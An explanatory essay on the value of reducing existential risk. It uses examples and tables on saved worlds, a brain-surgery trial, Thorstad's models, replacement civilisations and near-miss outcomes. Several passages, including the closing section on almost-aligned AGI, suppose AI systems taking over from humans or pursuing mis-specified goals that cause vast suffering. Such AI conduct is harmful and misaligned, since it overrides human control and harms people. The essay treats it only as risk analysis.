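The effort still does some good in this example because even the badly run world is better than extinction. Suppose the badly run world had a value of −5%. The average across both kinds of world would still be +7%, but the saved worlds would average 0.95 × (−5%) + 0.05 × 19%, or −3.8%. Preventing catastrophes could therefore do harm even if the future is good on average.

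All this assumes that the effort prevents the same share of catastrophes in both kinds of world. If it prevents one in ten, it cuts the risk by 0.2 percentage points in the well-run world and 3.8 points in the badly run one, an average of two points. Another effort might cut the risk by two points in each world, perhaps by removing a threat from asteroids. The table shows the average value of the worlds that each effort saves.

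| Value of the badly run world | Average of both worlds | Saved by preventing one catastrophe in ten | Saved by cutting risk two points in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1% | 10% | 1.9% | 10% |
| −1% | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| −5% | 7% | −3.8% | 7% |

If the effort reduces risk by the same amount in both worlds, the saved worlds are no worse than average and the problem disappears. An effort that prevents one catastrophe in ten breaks even when the badly run world is worth −1%, even though the average future is then still worth 9%.

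Many real efforts will fall somewhere in between. With the badly run world at −5%, an effort helps as long as it removes less than 3.8 times (19 divided by 5) as much risk there as in the well-run world. Preventing one catastrophe in ten removes 19 times as much, well above that limit.

### Whether dangerous worlds have worse futures

The example depends on a strong link between danger and a poor future. MacAskill and Trammell expect such a link because a world that comes close to catastrophe is probably "a shambles in other ways, too". They also describe a case in which greater danger would go with a better future. We do not know how much an AI system could do, in principle, with a given amount of computation. If it could do a great deal, AI may become dangerous very quickly, which would make it more likely to take control from humans. But the same computation could then also produce more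 of whatever is valuable.

Suppose the risk of AI takeover is 30% if computation can achieve a great deal and 10% if it can't, and that the future is worth 15% in the first case and 5% in the second. If both cases are equally likely, the average future is worth 10%, but the futures saved by preventing a takeover are worth 12.5% on average. Forethought thinks the argument about badly run worlds is stronger, because it is unclear how closely computational efficiency is linked to either risk or value, but acknowledges that this is debatable.

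Trammell's example of war raises another doubt. A commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* pointed out that one person's decision to start a nuclear war may be weak evidence of how people generally behave. The decision may have depended on the situation, or the person may have been unusual. And if human behaviour can change, the decision is evidence only of how people behave now.

To illustrate this objection, suppose a peaceful world is worth 19%, a violent one is worth −5%, and the two are equally likely. If an all-out war is 19 times as likely in the violent world, preventing such wars saves worlds worth −3.8% on average, as before. If it is only one and a half times as likely, 60% of the saved worlds are violent and the average is +4.6%. So even if war is good evidence of a violent world, it may not be strong enough evidence to make the average value of the saved worlds negative.

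Accidents weaken the link further, because a false alarm could start a nuclear war even in a fairly peaceful world. Much of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work should reduce that risk too. Trammell accepted the point and said there might not be much difference between the initiative's work and asteroid deflection after all.

Another commenter doubted that we need to think much about which world we are saving, arguing that broad considerations, such as agents' tendency to seek what makes them happy, largely determine the value of the long-run future. If these considerations apply equally to worlds that nearly fought a final war and worlds that did not, V is about the same in every state and the covariance is close to zero. Trammell agreed that a full analysis might support this, but he thought that until somebody had done one, "properly analyze the considerations" was better advice than "minimize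 existential risk".

It is also unclear whether we should count our own choices as evidence. One commenter suggested that our decision to restrain malicious people shows that others will restrain them in future, which would make the saved world look better. Evidential decision theory allows this inference because it treats a choice as evidence about the world, while causal decision theory does not, because it counts only what the choice brings about. Trammell left the question open.

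A later reader said they often used the argument when comparing efforts to improve the long-term future, but were not sure it had ever led them to a useful conclusion. That is understandable, because the calculation needs estimates of the risk and value in each possible state, and nobody has good estimates of either for human extinction.

### When survival is unlikely

Efforts to improve the future if humanity survives face a related problem, because they help only in the worlds where it does. Most of those worlds are ordinary if survival is likely, but if it is unlikely, many of them survived because something strange happened.

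Suppose 90% of possible worlds are ordinary and 10% are strange, perhaps because civilisation has collapsed or a coup has stopped the development of dangerous technology. Suppose also that half the strange worlds survive. If 90% of the ordinary worlds survive too, only about 6% of the survivors are strange. If only 5% of the ordinary worlds survive, about 53% of the survivors are strange. Anyone who expects a disaster but wants to improve the future in case it does not happen therefore has to plan for worlds where familiar trends no longer hold.

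The strange worlds may also have little in common with each other. Suppose advanced AI will kill everyone if governments behave as expected. Humanity might survive because governments are unusually sensible and act on early warnings, or because they are unusually reckless and start a nuclear war that halts AI development. A policy that moves power from AI companies to governments may be good in the first case and bad in the second. Whatever upheaval saved humanity might also undo the policy.

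Humanity's survival can even be evidence about moral questions. If humans are special in some way, perhaps machines can never match us, and perhaps other animals matter less than we do. If someone thinks that machines as capable as humans would probably kill everyone, learning that humanity has survived should make them think it more likely that such machines are impossible. They should then also think it more likely that humans are special and that other animals matter less.

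However, worlds that survive against low odds are not always unusual. If survival depended on one chance event, such as the random starting values used to train a single AI system, the surviving worlds would be ordinary in every other way.

Even when survival is likely, uncertainty can reduce the value of trying to improve the future. The future may go well or badly whatever we do, and in either case trying to improve it changes little. In a model from Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?*, accounting for this possibility makes such efforts look about half as promising.

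### Measuring the effect in brain surgery

Nobody can compare the worlds an effort saves with the worlds that would have survived anyway, but doctors can make a similar comparison between groups of patients, using figures from the RESCUEicp trial.

In the trial described by Hutchinson (2016), 52 hospitals in 20 countries enrolled, between 2004 and 2014, patients aged 10 to 65 with a severe brain injury. The pressure inside each patient's skull had stayed above 25 mm Hg for one to twelve hours, despite treatments such as sedation and, in some cases, draining fluid or cooling the body. The researchers randomly assigned patients to the two treatments. Two investigators who did not know the patients' groups scored each patient's outcome on an eight-point scale.

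Doctors could still operate on patients in the medical group who got worse, and they did so in 37% of cases. The trial therefore compares operating straight away with operating only if other treatment fails, and may understate the operation's effect.

Kolias, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Outcomes Among Patients With Traumatic Intracranial Hypertension*, followed the patients for two years. The table gives the full results at twelve months and the difference between the groups at each date. A positive difference means the outcome was more common after surgery.

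| Outcome | Surgery, 12 months | Medical, 12 months | Difference, 6 months | Difference, 12 months | Difference, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 30.4% | 52.0% | −22.1 | −21.5 | −20.5 |
| Vegetative state | 6.2% | 1.7% | +6.3 | +4.5 | +4.3 |
| Lower severe disability (dependent on others) | 18.0% | 14.0% | +7.5 | +4.1 | +2.2 |
| Upper severe disability (independent at home only) | 13.4% | 3.9% | +7.4 | +9.5 | +6.5 |
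| Lower moderate disability | 10.3% | 7.8% | −0.1 | +2.5 | +4.7 |
| Upper moderate disability | 11.9% | 12.3% | +3.9 | −0.4 | +2.8 |
| Lower good recovery (some remaining problems) | 7.2% | 3.9% | −0.7 | +3.3 | +2.5 |
| Upper good recovery (no problems) | 2.6% | 4.5% | −2.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 |

At two years, 33.5% of the surgical group and 54.0% of the medical group had died, so most of the benefit in survival lasted.

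At six months, 68% of survivors in the medical group were at least independent at home, compared with 36% of the extra survivors. Trammell's argument would lead us to expect this, since the patients whom only surgery can save probably have worse injuries. By twelve months, the figures were 67% and 59%, so most of the gap had closed.

However, nobody can identify the patients whom surgery saved, so the researchers infer how they fared by subtracting one group's results from the other's. Surgery may also have changed the outcome for patients who would have lived anyway. For example, fewer surgical patients recovered completely, which extra survivors cannot explain. This could be due to chance or to harm from the operation. The expected value of offering surgery is the same in either case, because it depends only on the total difference between the groups.

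An earlier trial, DECRA, shows how much the choice of patients matters. Hutchinson notes that the DECRA surgeons operated much sooner, once the pressure had been above 20 mm Hg for 15 minutes within an hour. About the same share of patients died with surgery (19%) as without it (18%), so surgery saved few if any extra patients to offset the worse outcomes in the surgical group at six months. *Current Management and Future Challenges*, a review of treatment for severe brain injury, reports that guidelines now recommend the operation for late rises in pressure that have not responded to other treatment.

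### How the verdict depends on the value of survival

To judge the operation by expected value, we need a value for each outcome. Researchers often estimate these values by offering people a hypothetical gamble. A person chooses between living in a given state of health for certain and taking a treatment that will bring either perfect health or immediate death. If the person finds the two options equally good when the chance of perfect health is 30%, the state is worth 0.30 on a scale where death is zero and perfect health is one. A state that the person considers worse than death gets a negative value.

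In *Surrogate Perceptions of Disability after Hospitalization for Traumatic Brain Injury* (2024), Maiga, Cook and colleagues presented such gambles to 298 people responsible for a patient with a brain injury. The median value was −0.06 for a vegetative state, −0.01 for lower severe disability and 0.30 for upper severe disability.

Take 0.30 as the value of being independent only at home, and assume 0.6 for moderate disability and 0.9 for good recovery. Let w be the value of surviving either in a vegetative state or dependent on others. At six months, the better outcomes contribute 7.4 × 0.30 + 3.7 × 0.6 − 2.9 × 0.9, or 1.8, for every 100 patients. Surgery also leaves 13.9 more patients in the two worst states. Doing the same for the later dates gives the value of surgery per 100 patients, in units of one patient in perfect health:

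- Six months: 1.8 + 13.9w
- Twelve months: 5.4 + 8.6w
- Twenty-four months: 6.5 + 6.5w

| Value of the two worst states (w) | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +6.0 | +7.9 | +8.5 |
| 0 (no better or worse than death) | +1.8 | +5.4 | +6.5 |
| −0.25 | −1.7 | +3.2 | +4.9 |
| −0.50 | −5.1 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| −1 | −12.0 | −3.2 | 0.0 |

The break-even value of w is −0.13 at six months, −0.62 at twelve and about −1 at twenty-four. On the six-month results, surgery does harm if the two worst states are even slightly worse than death. On the twenty-four-month results, it helps unless those states are at least as far below death as perfect health is above it.

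These break-even values are rough. The differences in moderate disability and good recovery are small enough that they could be due to chance, and the values given to those outcomes are assumptions. The table also records how patients were doing at only three points in time, so the two-year column leaves out anything they suffered before they improved. The Neurocritical Care Society's *Does surgical treatment of refractory traumatic intracranial hypertension improve outcomes?* (2023) also warns that the loss of patients between follow-ups may have biased the results. The two-year analysis included only 356 of the original 408 patients.

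The same commentary reports that 30.4% of surgical patients improved by at least one step on the scale between six months and two years, compared with 14.5% of medical patients. Part of this gap exists because more medical patients had died and so could not improve. Among patients still alive at two years, about 45% of surgical patients and 31% of medical patients had improved.

The calculation shows that the family would have to say which states the patient considers worse than death and how strong those preferences are. Lazaridis recommends surgery for a patient who would be content to manage alone at home. On the six-month figures, though, surgery is the better choice only if that patient does not consider the worst outcomes much worse than death.

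### Who should value the outcomes

With Maiga and colleagues' median values for all three severe states, surgery is worth +1.4 at six months and +6.2 at two years. But their survey respondents disagreed widely. A quarter valued a vegetative state at −0.50 or less, and a quarter valued lower severe disability at −0.30 or less. Someone who held both those values and thought life with upper severe disability was about as bad as death would judge surgery harmful at six and twelve months and slightly helpful at two years.

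The answers also depend on whom researchers ask. Wilson, Shinall and colleagues (2020), in *Worse Than Death*, surveyed 3,235 members of the public. More than 75% rated a vegetative state as worse than death, and about half said the same of lower severe disability. Weppner, Yim and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Determine Health Utility States After a Traumatic Brain Injury*, compared the public's answers with those of severe brain injury survivors and their caregivers. Most of the public considered lower severe disability worse than death, but most survivors and caregivers did not. Lazaridis calls this kind of gap the disability paradox, in which people without a disability underestimate how good life with one can be.

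But experience does not always make people more positive. The relatives and other representatives in Maiga and colleagues' survey gave upper severe disability a lower value than the public did, and 65% of them rated lower severe disability as worse than death. The review *Health State Preference Weights for the Glasgow Outcome Scale* found only five suitable studies of such values. Their results differed considerably, and all five had a high risk of bias.

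Bodien, Borsi and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives of Persons With Lived Experience on Acceptable Outcome*, asked 252 people with a brain injury and 256 caregivers what was the lowest level of recovery they would find acceptable. Both groups most often chose being able to answer yes or no. Researchers commonly set a much higher standard, calling an outcome favourable only if the person is completely independent at home.

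Surveys of survivors have their own selection problem. People in a vegetative state cannot answer, and Weppner and colleagues included only survivors who could understand the survey and consent to it. Only eight of the 297 survivors in their analysis had lower severe disability, a state the respondents were helping to value.

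## When reducing a risk achieves little

An effort can save good outcomes and still be worth very little. In the basic formula, its value is d, the rise in the chance of survival, times the gap between the value of survival and the value of the fallback outcome. The gap is small if another disaster soon follows, if something almost as good would take humanity's place, or if the surviving future falls far short of what it could be. The rise is small if the disaster is already almost certain or almost impossible.

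### Other risks remain

Curing a patient's pneumonia adds little to their life if they also have advanced cancer. Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski built a model that applies this reasoning to humanity, and the philosopher David Thorstad extended it in *High risk, low reward*. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The risk of extinction in each century is r, and nothing of value comes after extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

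v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = **v(1 − r)/r**.

The future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 times as much if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose an effort cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The effort therefore gains

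(f × r) × (v/r) = **f × v**.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving it is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. As Harris explains in *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, a high risk means the future is probably short, so there is less to save, while a low risk leaves less risk to remove.

Even an effort that removed all of this century's risk would gain only v. That is a lot, since v covers the lives of billions of people, but it is far less than the astronomical value that Bostrom and others have claimed for such work. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. It gains 0.05v if the risk is 20% per century, and v if it is 1%.

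Most efforts also address only one threat among several. If biological weapons account for b of the total risk r, cutting that part by a fraction f gains only f × (b/r) × v. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies this point to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They supposed that $250 billion would cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%, and that 10 billion people would live on Earth for the next million years if humanity survived. Using the highest of their three estimates of the risk, they estimated that the spending would save a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the spending reduces the risk only in this century, it rises to between $250 and $1,000. He puts the cost of saving a year of life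 through the best global health charities at about $100.

Longer-lasting efforts achieve more, but less than one might expect. Removing all risk for the next ten centuries gains 10v. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, from 20% to 18%, raises the value of the future from 4v to about 4.6v. Assuming that life keeps improving also adds little when risk is high. If the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the hundredth a hundred times as much, and so on, a 10% cut in this century's risk gains 0.5v when the risk is 20% per century. The same cut gains 50v when the risk is 0.2%, because humanity is much more likely to reach the better centuries.

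### The time of perils

Someone who thinks the present is very dangerous can still put a very high value on reducing the danger if they think it is temporary. According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000v instead of 5v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth still raises the chance of survival by two points, but the gain is now 20v instead of 0.1v.

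The table shows how much the same cut in risk gains if the dangerous period lasts longer. The columns from two centuries onwards are Thorstad's results, and the first column follows from his formula.

| Risk per century afterwards | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
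| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The gain shrinks from left to right because humanity has to survive every dangerous century to reach the safe ones. At a 20% risk per century, the chance of surviving ten dangerous centuries is about 11%. If there are fifty, the safe centuries after them add almost nothing.

All these figures assume that an average century is good. If it is bad, v is negative and safety in later centuries multiplies the harm, so in the first example the loss, too, would grow 200-fold. Good and bad futures may also last for different lengths of time. Suppose there is a 90% chance that future centuries will be worth +1 each, with an extinction risk of 1% per century, and a 10% chance that they will be worth −1 each, under a worldwide dictatorship so stable that the risk is only 0.1%. The good future would last 100 centuries on average and be worth 100 in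 total, while the bad one would last 1,000 centuries and be worth −1,000. The expected value of survival is then 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, even though the good future is nine times as likely.

### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough or soon enough. People who think the risk is high now usually attribute it to powerful new technologies, and later technologies will probably be even more powerful. Anyone who expects the risk to fall therefore needs to explain why humanity will learn to control those technologies.

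Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague and tries to work out how much difference particular virtues could make. For example, a government that cares only about its own citizens will do too little to prevent human extinction, and a united world would do more. But the largest countries each contain more than 5% of the world's people, so uniting them with everyone else would multiply the number of people their governments care about by less than 20, which is far from enough.

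Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. However, Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from all natural causes this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes. Most of the rest comes from engineered diseases and AI, and Thorstad sees little reason to think a few colonists on Mars would be safe from either. Settlements around distant stars might be safe, but they are probably thousands of years away.

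The economic argument is stronger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) treats safety as a luxury. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they are willing to give up more consumption to reduce the risk. The risk therefore rises while a society is poor and falls once it is rich. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, this can happen even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last, and even if policymakers care little about the distant future.

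Thorstad had criticised an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner, in which consumption caused the risk. In the new model technology causes it, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this change answers his criticism. But Thorstad also objected that technology meant to make people safer can itself be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. His other objection was that the model describes what a society would do if it chose the best policy, whereas real governments spend too little on global safety because each receives only part of the benefit. The model is therefore better evidence that societies can afford lasting safety than that governments will pay for it.

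Advanced AI might also end the dangerous period, for instance by helping a single authority control all the other risks. Thorstad leaves this argument aside as too large for his paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his work, takes it up and adds that some risks do not recur. Each year of nuclear standoff brings a new chance of war, but humanity may face the danger of creating superintelligent AI only once. Some feared technologies may also turn out to be impossible, and so never have posed a danger. The reply gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, though this is a subjective judgement.

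Even a small chance of lasting safety makes a large difference to the calculation. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk will fall to 0.1% after this century and a 95% chance that it will stay at 20%. A 10% cut in this century's risk then gains 0.05 × 20v + 0.95 × 0.1v, or about 1.1v. That is 11 times the gain without any chance of lasting safety, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely case. Thorstad has accepted that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis would give work to reduce risk astronomical value. To conclude that the value is small, one therefore has to be almost certain that the hypothesis is false, or refuse to let small probabilities of vast gains decide the matter.

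Uncertainty about a constant risk has a similar effect. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% per year, which gives humanity an expected 1,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high, and a tenth of it would give 10,000 years. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years. A constant risk of about 0.018% per year would give the same expectation, and this rate is much closer to Ng's than to Stern's.

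Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* extends the model to 20 combinations of assumptions about how risk and value might change over time. In one kind of scenario, humanity faces several periods of unusually high risk, which the report calls Great Filters. The time of perils is the special case with only one Great Filter. If three more lay just ahead and humanity had an even chance of surviving each, the 20v in the earlier example would fall to about 2.5v.

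The value of reducing risk is finite in all 20 scenarios, so no scenario outweighs the others just because it is possible. The value is very large in only some scenarios, where it generally depends on the reduction lasting a long time. Rethink Priorities considers how long the reduction lasts one of the most important things to measure, and suggests that it may be implausible for an effort to last long enough.

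### When something else would take humanity's place

In Thorstad's model, nothing of value follows human extinction. But other animals would probably survive most of the disasters that could kill every human, and over hundreds of millions of years some might evolve enough intelligence to build a civilisation. Aliens might settle this part of the universe instead. If AI caused the extinction, it might settle space itself. In each case the fallback outcome, X, is no longer zero.

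Suppose human survival is worth 100, and another civilisation worth 80 is certain to arise if humans die out. Preventing extinction then gains 20, rather than the 100 it would gain if nothing replaced humanity. If the other civilisation is worth −80, preventing extinction gains 180, because it also prevents a bad replacement.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect another civilisation to be worse by human standards. What people would value after careful thought probably depends partly on human culture and the human brain, so humanity's descendants are more likely to share those values than aliens or intelligent descendants of today's animals are. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that the other civilisation would have a lower ratio of value to disvalue, and work out what follows for optimists and pessimists about the human future.

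Suppose the other civilisation has a 50% chance of arising, that the value and disvalue it would produce add up to the same total as humanity's, and that its ratio of value to disvalue would be a third of humanity's.

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Human future | 150 value, 50 disvalue: +100 | 50 value, 150 disvalue: −100 |
| Other civilisation | 100 value, 100 disvalue: 0 | 20 value, 180 disvalue: −160 |
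| Fallback outcome (even chance of the other civilisation) | 0 | −80 |
| Gain from human survival | +100 | −20 |

The optimist's estimate doesn't change, but the pessimist now thinks that preventing extinction does a fifth of the harm it seemed to do. If the chance of replacement were above 62.5%, the pessimist should want humanity to survive, despite expecting the human future to be bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude from their own rough guesses that pessimists should move considerably towards favouring survival and optimists should lower their estimates moderately.

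The argument is weaker if other civilisations would care about things that are neither good nor bad by human standards. If their futures contained only a quarter as much value and disvalue, the pessimist would put them at −40, and human survival would still be worth −60 even if replacement were certain. Some readers of an early draft of the article also rejected its starting point, because they thought their considered values would not depend on being human.

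MacAskill and Trammell, writing for Forethought, think that if humans alone died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation. They put the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at about even if no civilisation from Earth did so. They also give a formula for how aliens affect the share of its potential that humanity's future can be expected to achieve. Let f be the expected value of that future before we consider aliens, and f\* the value of the best feasible one. Without us, aliens would use a fraction A of the resources that we would have used. If both civilisations exist, they split the contested resources evenly, and aliens are expected to use theirs as well as we use ours. The share is then

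**(f − fA/2) / (f\* − fA/2)**,

where fA/2 is the value that aliens would have created with the resources we take from them. If f is 10, f\* is 100 and A is 50%, the share falls from 10% to 7.7%. Subtracting the same amount from both numbers takes away a quarter of the expected value but only a fortieth of the best feasible value. The formula leaves out the contested resources that humanity would lose to the aliens. Counting those as well brings the share down to about 6.9%.

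The possibility of aliens also makes some disasters worse than others. Suppose our part of the universe would be worth 100 if humanity survived. If a pandemic ended all intelligent life from Earth, we would expect aliens to use half the resources, for a total of 50. But an AI that took over and filled space with worthless structures would compete with the aliens and might leave them only a quarter, for a total of 25. Averting the AI takeover therefore gains 75, compared with 50 for averting the pandemic.

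### How far the surviving future falls short

Preventing extinction may also achieve less than it seems because the future it protects is mediocre. Forethought's model of surviving and flourishing treats the expected value of the long-term future as a product:

**expected value ≈ S × F**.

*Surviving*, S, is the probability that nothing happens this century to make the future almost worthless. *Flourishing*, F, is the expected value of the future if we survive in this sense, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill and Trammell define the best feasible future as one so good that we would put the chance of anything better at only one in 10,000.

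They suggest 80% for survival (S) and 10% for flourishing (F) as an illustration. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1% of the best feasible value. Raising F by one point adds 0.01 × 0.80, or 0.8%. A one-point gain in F is therefore worth as much as an eight-point gain in S. The worlds that an effort saves may be worse than average, which would widen the gap.

Comparing gains of one percentage point may be unfair, since F has 90 points of room for improvement and S has only 20. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare the effects of closing 1% of each gap. Closing 1% of the survival gap raises S by 0.2 points and adds 0.02% of the best feasible value. Closing 1% of the flourishing gap raises F by 0.9 points and adds 0.72%, or 36 times as much. Across the values of S and F that they consider reasonable, this ratio ranges from 1.9 to 9,801, and their best guess is about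 100.

This depends almost entirely on F. If the future were already likely to be close to the best feasible one, survival would be the larger problem. With S at 80% and F at 90%, one point of survival is worth slightly more than one point of flourishing. An estimate of 10% for F implies that most futures in which we survive fall short of most of their potential, for example because people settle on mistaken values and make them permanent.

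The model also leaves out what a point costs. If the money that buys one point of flourishing could buy ten points of survival, survival would be the better purchase in the 80% and 10% example. MacAskill and Trammell say that if the case for work on flourishing fails, it probably fails on cost. A company, foundation or government can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic without anyone else's agreement, but settling who owns the resources of space, or what rights AI systems should have, takes laws and often treaties, which some people would oppose out of self-interest. Many of these questions will also arise only after AI has become much more capable, and by then early work may be irrelevant. The work could also take so many years to have an effect that it comes too late.

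They do see grounds for hope. Ten years earlier, they were very sceptical that anyone could do much about the risk of an AI takeover, but researchers then found useful projects and founded organisations to carry them out. They also expect work on flourishing to be 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, because most people want to avoid dying but few think about how distant resources will be used. Overall, they guess that it is 10 to 100 times less tractable, which roughly cancels that advantage. At worst, these two guesses would make work on flourishing ten times less promising, before accounting for the size of the problem. It would still be more promising than work on survival if the problem is about 100 times as large, as they think most likely, but not if it is only 1.9 times as large, the bottom of their range.

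### Risks that effort hardly changes

The remaining possibility is that survival would be very valuable but the effort barely changes its probability. In Thorstad's first example, you have a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but if you survive, you will probably live a long and happy life. In the second, you have a 20% chance of dying on each day of the next year.

Removing the danger on one day of the weekend would raise your chance of survival from 64% to 80%. Removing it on one day of the year would raise your chance by the same proportion, but the odds against your survival would still be more than a billion billion billion to one. Thorstad concludes that in the second case it makes more sense to spend your effort on enjoying the time you have.

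Effort can also achieve little when survival is almost certain, since there is hardly any risk left to remove. If we plot the chance of survival against total effort, we might therefore expect an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A common choice for this shape is the logistic curve, where equal amounts of effort multiply the odds of survival by the same number. The table shows what happens if an effort doubles the odds.

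| Chance of survival before | Chance after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 99.95% | 0.05 |

The same effort achieves more than 300 times as much when the probability is 50% as when it is 99.9%. Where the curve is flat, an effort that makes things worse also does little harm.

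Real risks don't have to follow this curve. Asteroids were never likely to wipe out humanity in any one century, so searching for them could reduce the risk only slightly. But searching is cheap, and the number of lives at stake is enormous. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill estimate that early searches in the 1980s and 1990s cost 14 cents for each life they could be expected to save. A single measure can also eliminate what remains of a risk, as a vaccine can for a disease.

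The expected gain from reducing a risk also depends on the reason for the probability someone gives. One person may put the chance of survival at 50% because the outcome is finely balanced. Another may give the same figure because they think survival is either 99.9% likely or 0.1% likely and cannot tell which. Doubling the odds of survival gains 16.7 percentage points on the first view but only about 0.07 on the second, because the outcome is nearly settled either way. Someone who is 90% sure that survival is 99.9% likely, but gives a 10% chance that the outcome is finely balanced, should expect a gain of about 1.7 percentage points, almost all of it from the less likely possibility.

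## When a partial success is worse than failure

Some Buddhists free captive animals as an act of mercy. The custom has become a trade, in which organisations order birds in bulk from dealers and hunters wait to recapture them after release. The process can injure or kill the birds. These particular birds would be better off if people cared less about them, because they were trapped only to be set free.

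The basic formula leaves out cases like this because it assumes that an effort either averts the disaster or changes nothing. A *near miss* is an attempt that almost reaches its goal and so produces something worse than if nobody had made it. (In accident reports the phrase means nearly the opposite, an accident that almost happened but did no harm.)

### Three outcomes

Give failure the value 0, a near miss −B and full success +G. If an effort raises the chance of full success by a and the chance of a near miss by m, its value is

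**a × G − m × B.**

Suppose a project has a 30% chance of full success, a 10% chance of a near miss and a 60% chance of failure. More funding would raise the chance of full success to 34% and of a near miss to 13%. If G is 100, the funding is worth 4 − 0.03B, so it does more harm than good if B is above about 133.

| Loss from a near miss (B) | Project without the funding | Project with the funding | Value of the funding |
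|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +25 | +27.5 | +2.5 |
| 100 | +20 | +21 | +1 |
| 133 | +16.7 | +16.7 | 0 |
| 200 | +10 | +8 | −2 |
| 300 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

When B is 200, the project is worth having, but the extra funding makes it worse. The original project has three chances of success for every chance of a near miss, while the funding adds only four chances of success for every three chances of a near miss. Anyone who judged the funding by the project's overall odds would approve it by mistake.

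By contrast, spending money on turning near misses into full successes raises expected value. Shifting three percentage points of probability from near misses to full success adds 0.03 × (G + B), or 9 when B is 200, and the gain is larger when a near miss would be worse.

### Almost getting AI right

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. *Alignment* researchers try to make AI pursue the goals people intend. If they made no progress, an AGI might pursue only a goal like making paperclips. An almost aligned AGI might fill space with minds like ours but get something important about them wrong.

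In Tomasik's simplest example, designers give an AGI a function V that perfectly describes human values and tell it to maximise V. If an error puts a minus sign in front of V, the AGI will seek the worst possible outcome. The more accurately V describes human values, the worse the result. Tomasik hopes the example is unrealistic, and notes that engineers could guard against such errors with self-correcting memory or with independent teams that each specify the goal.

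People have made a similar mistake in writing. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a message from hackers that warned of an attack on Podesta's email account. Charles Delavan, a member of the IT staff, replied that the warning was "legitimate" and that Podesta needed a new password at once. He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". His reply led the aide to give the hackers access, whereas gibberish would have done no harm.

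In Tomasik's other example, people ask an AGI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but it slightly misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. These minds would suffer far less intensely than the victims of a reversed goal, because the AGI would not be trying to hurt them, but there could be enormous numbers of them.

Persuading people to care about animals could make this second outcome worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a person about 85 billion, so by Tomasik's rough estimate an AGI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. If it had learned to value cows, it might create vast numbers of cow minds with the same fault. Anyone who gives a cow more than 1/28 the moral weight of a person would consider this worse than the same fault in human minds.

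### The rise and fall of near-miss risk

Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue first rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up. If nobody does alignment research, there is almost no near-miss risk, because nobody is aiming at human values. Perfect research would also leave no near-miss risk. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so more research raises it before the peak and lowers it after.

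In a simple model, research starts to do good at a different point from where near-miss risk peaks. Suppose that an AGI has to aim at human values and get the details right, and that research gives each of these an independent probability e. Full success then has probability e², and a near miss, in which the AGI has the right aim but the wrong details, has probability e(1 − e). The results for G = 100 are as follows.

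| e | Full success | Near miss | Total value if B = 100 | Total value if B = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 6% | 19% | −12.5 | −50 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 | −50 |
| 75% | 56% | 19% | +37.5 | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | +100 | +100 |

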